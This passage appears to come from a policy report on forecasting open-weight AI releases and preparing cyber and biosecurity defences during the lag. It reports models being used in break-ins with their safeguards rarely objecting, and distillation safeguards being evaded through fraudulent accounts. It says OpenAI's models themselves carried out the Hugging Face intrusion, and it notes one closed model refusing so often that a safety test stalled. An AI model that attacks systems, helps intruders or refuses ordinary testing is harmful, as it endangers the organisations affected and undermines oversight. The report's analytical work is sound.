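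The public would notice the slowdown less than any one company would. If five developers each release a model every six months, evenly spaced, a new one appears about every five weeks. If all five slow to one a year, the gap grows to about ten weeks. The lag behind closed models would grow much more if each model were also weaker, which could happen if developers used fewer chips without training for longer.

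Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that controls could also harm safety, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to skimp on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some merit. Zhipu's two weeks of safety tests before releasing GLM-5.3 took computing power as well as time.

### Limits on distillation

Distillation can be a very cheap source of training material. A million answers from a closed model, at 10,000 tokens each and $30 per million tokens, cost $300,000. Paying experts $50 for each answer instead would cost $50 million. Neither figure includes the cost of training on the answers.

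Closed developers can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. Federal investigators cited by the House chairmen say Chinese developers got around such limits with fraudulent accounts and proxy networks.

OpenAI and Anthropic have stepped up their efforts. A person familiar with Zhipu's plans told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason Zhipu delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights that it had planned to release in November. On 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, better design can make up for some of what developers lose to the safeguards.

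Limits on distillation make keeping up with the frontier more expensive, especially for tasks where answers are hard to check. In mathematics and programming, a developer can have its own model generate many answers and train on those that pass a test. It can also learn from other companies' open models, so a developer that gets past Anthropic's safeguards may help the others by publishing its weights. Lambert doubts that distillation determines how far behind Chinese models are.

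The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* takes the opposite view of how much the American measures matter. Only one anonymous source links Zhipu's delay to the safeguards, and the chip rule arrived in the same month, so the delay cannot settle the question. Better evidence would come from a developer that has plenty of chips but can no longer distil closed models. If it fell further behind those models over several months, the White House would have a stronger case that distillation had kept it close to them.

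Even effective limits would mainly lower the quality of open models rather than prevent their release, because a developer has already paid for training when it decides whether to publish. A weaker model would also earn less in fees, which makes releasing it more attractive.

### Could Beijing close most of the supply?

China's government has more direct power over these releases than the US government does, because it can give the developers orders. In June and early July 2026, its Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. The Straits Times, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the limits might cover only future models and might never take effect. Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington could use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software.

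Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system at a meeting in May. Developers would only have to register basic open source tools. More advanced technology would need a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them inside China. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *A Shifting AI Policy Landscape* calls a similar possibility "selective openness", in which good-enough models stay open.

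Yet the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues in July that nobody in government was pressing them to close their weights. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories may not have known about the plans, that officials may disagree, or that the plans may be narrower than a general move to closed weights. Alibaba and Zhipu probably knew, since they attended the ministry's meetings. The ministry's October proposal fits a narrow plan better, because it would require approval before companies share frontier models abroad but would approve open source technology automatically.

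If Beijing removed that automatic approval, it could stop most new releases near the frontier at once, because Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Meituan would all have to comply. China has already overridden commercial interests in AI, ordering Meta in April to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. But an order could not recall K3 or any other model that people have already downloaded.

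Beijing has economic and political reasons to keep these models open. Chinese laboratories depend on foreign customers for much of their growth, and many of those customers want weights they can run outside China. The State Council has also called for an open source community with "international influence". These reasons make a complete closure unlikely while Chinese models are roughly as capable as the best American ones. They would carry less weight for a model that could find serious flaws in China's own banks and power stations, since attackers anywhere could use it once it was published.

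Talks between Washington and Beijing do not seem to have covered open weight releases. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account included a call for human control of AI. Chinese contacts most often asked Graylin and colleagues for the removal of companies from American sanctions and export control lists. The United States could offer this in negotiations, because it can relist a company whose government breaks an agreement. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a deal about them would have to cover models before release.

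### Would another country fill the gap?

Opponents of restrictions often argue that if one country stops releasing open models, developers elsewhere will release them instead. Events in 2026 support this argument when the country is the United States. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, but open models continued to improve because Chinese companies released stronger ones within months.

If Chinese developers pulled back from open weight releases, they would leave a larger gap. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam 1.0 would be among the best remaining models, but both are behind the strongest Chinese ones. Mistral in France and the Swiss universities that trained Apertus are further behind. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN could not easily fill the gap either, because its Arabic model is a version of M3, from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

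American companies could also become less willing to release open models. Without Chinese competition, the company with the best open model would have a larger lead over free alternatives, and Habibi's results suggest that such a lead makes release less likely. Nvidia and the cloud companies would have more reason to pay for a replacement and could afford one, but money alone might not be enough to recruit the researchers. A gap of several months seems more likely than an immediate replacement or a permanent loss.

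The US government could also deliberately promote American alternatives to Chinese open weight models. If the open weight initiative that the House chairmen recommend succeeded, American businesses would no longer need Chinese models. But attackers in any country could download the American weights too, and the developer could not withdraw the copies they had downloaded.

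## How can safety policy use forecasts of open weight releases?

No government can stop every developer from releasing a strong open weight model, but outsiders can often tell that a release is coming. When a closed model gains a worrying ability, an open model will probably match it some months later. A government can treat the closed model as a warning and use those months to make the ability less dangerous.

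### Preparing during the lag

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between changing AI and adapting to it. A government can try to control which abilities AI systems have and who gets them, or it can take those abilities as given and change other things, such as the security of hospital computers, so that the abilities do less harm. Bernardi and colleagues argue that control alone becomes less feasible as the cost of developing advanced AI falls.

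Toner named this interval the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Although training the best model costs more every year, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls very quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep one dangerous ability from terrorists indefinitely would therefore have to watch more and more people. Toner prefers to delay the spread a little and prepare hard in the meantime. Governments can also lengthen the buffer by spotting an ability sooner, for example by measuring how much current models help novices.

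The approach makes several assumptions:

- **A closed model shows the ability first, and outsiders can test it.** Closed laboratories keep some models to themselves, so the warning can come late.
- **Attackers cannot use the ability yet.** A hacker had already broken into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, whose safeguards rarely objected, according to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.
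- **Older open models do not suddenly improve.** Toner warns that a new technique could make models already in circulation much better at hacking.
- **A defence exists, and the people who need it can put it in place in time.**

### Does the lag give cyber defenders enough time?

UK AISI tests models on 70 short hacking tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while the hardest call for ten years' experience. It also runs longer tests in which a model attacks a simulated company network on its own. One of these networks has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Nobody defends the simulated networks, so a model that succeeds in these tests might still fail against a well-defended bank. After testing Kimi K3, the British and American agencies judged that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself,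 once someone directed it and gave it initial access (TechInformed).

Such businesses had about six months' warning. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and K3, launched in July, could also solve some.

An open model may also be released with few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

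To use the warning a forecast gives, someone has to find a flaw and confirm that it is real. The software's maker then has to write and test a fix, and every organization that runs the software has to install it. AI speeds up the search for flaws but can make the rest of the work harder. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a cheap model can raise the total cost of security work if it produces many false alarms for people to check. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that verifies flaws found with AI and reports them to the organizations that need to act. Gold Eagle has begun sorting reports, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

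Nobody seems to have good figures for the whole process. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists the time from getting a model to having working protection among six important quantities that remain unmeasured. Commey does provide a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Here τ is the head start in years. On average, defenders take 1/μ years to deploy protection, and capable attackers take 1/λ years to get an equivalent model by another route, such as theft. Commey wrote the formula for a developer that gives selected defenders early access, but it also applies to the lag if defenders start work when the closed model appears. The table uses Commey's illustrative value of 0.95 for λ, which means attackers wait about 12.6 months on average.

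| Average time defenders need | Two-week head start | Four-month head start | Seven-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36% | 91% | 93% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's assumption) | 9% | 50% | 63% |
| 12 months | 4% | 25% | 35% |

The maker of a web browser can update millions of copies automatically, so it probably belongs in the top row. A hospital with old equipment that it cannot easily switch off probably belongs in the bottom row. For hacking, the lag of four to seven months is therefore long enough for some defenders and much too short for others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

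Governments should therefore start before any particular model alarms them, and help the slowest organizations first. They should also make sure that defenders can use the closed models. When Washington's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos in June, defenders who relied on those models lost part of their head start.

### Marginal risk when the baseline keeps moving

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assessed its marginal risk, which is the danger it would add beyond that already posed by existing models and tools. OpenAI delayed the release for extra safety tests, in which it trained the model to perform malicious tasks and measured how dangerous the model became. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI concluded gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing open or closed models.

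This is a much better test than asking the finished model harmful questions, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. After gpt-oss was released, hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case testing of this kind a necessary step before any open weight release. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI and Zhipu, which had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

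Özcan and colleagues criticize OpenAI's standard of comparison as a "moving target" that the company set for itself without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The companies may have tested privately, but either way, the next developer could include their models in its comparison.

Small increases in expected harm add up, even if every developer can truthfully say that each of its models made little difference. Suppose five developers each release two models a year, and each model raises the expected harm from misuse by 5% compared with the models already available. After ten releases, expected harm is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times what it was at the start of the year.

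A closed model is a poor baseline for an open one, even if both have the same abilities, because the developer of the closed model can still block users or fix a fault.

Comparing a model with today's alternatives helps show whether withholding it would do any good. A regulator could instead compare it with the models available on a fixed date, but might then block a model when an equally capable one was already free to download, which would sacrifice the benefits and prevent very little harm. Comparing today's open models with those of a year ago is still useful because it shows how fast the danger is growing, and therefore how fast governments need to prepare. If the total risk becomes unacceptable, one developer's restraint will not be enough, and governments will need an agreement that covers all developers.

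### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. Most models could remain open. A model that crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to approved researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might never qualify for open release.

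Tse and colleagues have a similar scheme with three zones. Developers may publish a green model's weights, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. The zone depends partly on how well society can cope, so a model that is too dangerous today could become acceptable once defences improve.

Neither proposal settles exactly where the thresholds should be. Limiting access to approved users also fails if the weights leak, as LLaMA's did in 2023. A sandbox reduces this danger, but researchers can do less in it than with their own copy of the weights.

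### Which conditions might firms accept?

A condition is easier to agree on if meeting it doesn't remove the developer's reason for releasing the model. The entries in this table are inferences from how developers earn money, and nobody has tested them.

| Reason to release | Notice to evaluators | Delay of a few months | Smaller models only | Approved users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell more chips or cloud computing | Survives | Mostly survives | Partly survives | Mostly lost |
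| Attract programmers and investors | Survives | Weaker | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |
| Reach customers who will not send data abroad | Survives | Postponed | Partly survives | Survives if they qualify |
| Collect fees from hosts | Survives | Postponed | Partly survives | Mostly survives |
| Undercut a stronger competitor | Survives | Weaker | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |

**Notice to evaluators** is the easiest condition for developers to accept. Moonshot already sold access to K3 for more than a week before it published the weights, and a developer has no competing hosts during such a period. Thirty days' notice would be a small burden for most companies and would give evaluators time for much more thorough tests.

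**A delay of several months** suits a developer with enough chips to serve its customers. Meta waited more than two months before releasing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Moonshot would find this harder, because it ran short of computing capacity within days of launching K3. The best open model also changed almost every month in the summer of 2026, so a developer that waited alone might release a model that competitors had already surpassed. It would lose much less if its competitors had to wait too.

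OpenAI and Google already release the weights of only their smaller models. If Moonshot did the same, it would lose much of its reason to release weights, since a small model attracts less attention and earns less from hosts.

Under **approved access**, Moonshot could send the weights only to hosts and customers that passed a security check. This would preserve more of its business than expected, because large hosts already need its agreement. Moonshot would lose the hobbyists and small companies that spread the model for free.

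Some developers of open models have voluntarily accepted conditions on their releases. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* supports staged releases and help for defenders, and the company previewed a smaller version of its Inkling model while holding back the weights for testing (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)). Zhipu gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and published the weights two weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Two weeks is useful for testing but too short for most defenders to deploy much protection.

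A developer's willingness to wait does not show that waiting makes anyone safer. Commey points out that a company can profit from restricting a model even when the restriction gives defenders no advantage. Another company may release too much because the harm from misuse falls on other people. Commey therefore suggests tying a delay to results, such as tested fixes and the number of systems protected.

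### Defenders who need their own models

Opponents of restrictions rely heavily on the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The attacker got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. After closed models refused to help, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and finished in hours what would usually take days (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). Using GLM-5.2 also kept the evidence, including the stolen credentials, inside the company.

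Hugging Face did not yet know that the attacker was a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's business depends on open models, but a defender under attack cannot wait for an AI company to review its account.

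Restrictions can also delay defenders more than attackers. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal a closed model or copy its abilities, while a small hospital can do neither. In Commey's illustrative figures, if the weights are not released, a capable attacker has a 61% chance of getting an equivalent model within a year, and an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the weights raises both to 100%, which adds 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender.

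Dependence on a few closed models also concentrates power. A company can refuse a customer, raise its prices or shut down a service, and a government can order it to cut off whole countries, as the US government did in June. Stopping dangerous models from spreading at all would require far more intrusive controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and inspection, even though it could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. AI weights have no equivalent, because people can copy them for almost nothing.

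These are good reasons to give defenders capable models, but they do not show that every model should be public. Commey's comparison leaves out petty criminals, who have few other ways to get a strong model and so gain almost the full benefit of a release. When Commey includes them, along with several other factors, the best policy depends on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44%, early access for defenders followed by release in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change a lot when Commey widens or narrows the ranges of the assumptions.

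Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack. Commey suggests this could be a model that its developer shares with vetted defenders but never publishes. Another option is an emergency mode in which closed developers lift some restrictions for responders whose identity they have already confirmed. Either option would have helped Hugging Face but would do little for a small company that nobody had approved in advance, so public models would still have some defensive value that these schemes could not replace.

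The main reply to the case for openness is that nobody can recall the weights. If a government allows the release of a dangerous model, attackers can keep it for good, whereas delaying a harmless one by three months deprives defenders and other users of three months of benefits. A short delay is therefore worthwhile when tests are incomplete and could still change the decision. The argument for delay is much weaker when an equally capable model is already public.

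### Harms that allow no failures

Preparation works best when each attack does limited damage and defenders can recover. For example, if criminals try to hack 20 companies and better security stops 90% of the attempts, two companies suffer instead of 20.

The same success rate would be far too low against an engineered disease that could spread around the world. If 20 groups tried to release one and each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. To reduce that chance to 5%, defences would have to stop about 99.7% of attempts. Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier and developing broadly effective medicines. A government could tighten screening rules fairly quickly, but new medicines would probably take years, far longer than the lag.

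For harms like this, policy has to focus on the model before release. One promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted later harmful training far better than models that developers had tried to make safe afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete, because a user can still give the model the missing information. But the method fits developers' commercial motives well, because very few customers pay for knowledge of dangerous pathogens. A developer can leave it out and still sell hosting, chips or customization. Hacking knowledge is harder to leave out, because programmers want models that can find security flaws.

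The field in which an attack occurs does not always determine the type of harm. An attack on a power grid could be both a cyber attack and a disaster too severe to tolerate even once. Toner also applies the argument for adaptation only to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work if AI systems themselves escaped human control.

### When the forecast is wrong

An open model may arrive earlier than expected, so governments should begin with protections that take effect within days or weeks. They should also keep a plan in case the model is released before the slower protections are finished. Under that plan, evaluators would need people and computers ready to test the model immediately, and operators of power stations and hospitals would need to know which systems to disconnect first.

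If the open model comes late or never comes, most of the preparation is still useful. Better security also protects against ordinary hackers and against people who misuse closed models. An official can compare the costs with a simple rule: prepare if

chance that the open model arrives before defenders would otherwise be ready × damage prevented > cost of preparing

If a programme costs $50 million and would prevent $400 million of damage if a model's weights are released, it is worth running whenever the chance of release is above 12.5%. An official should therefore make the same decision whether that chance is 65% or 92%.

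Restrictions on releases need better evidence, because they have fewer benefits if the forecast is wrong. Each should have an expiry date, after which the government must justify it again. Commey also lists events that should reopen a decision early: the release of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model, evidence that people have removed its safeguards, or a failure to deploy promised protections. For a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, reaching the expiry date should lead to another review, not automatic release.

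A forecast can also be wrong because developers stop publishing strong models. Attackers would then have to wait longer for new abilities, but so would defenders who run open models on their own machines. A government could prepare for this by paying a developer to supply hospitals, utilities and incident responders with models they can run themselves, whether or not the developer publishes the weights.
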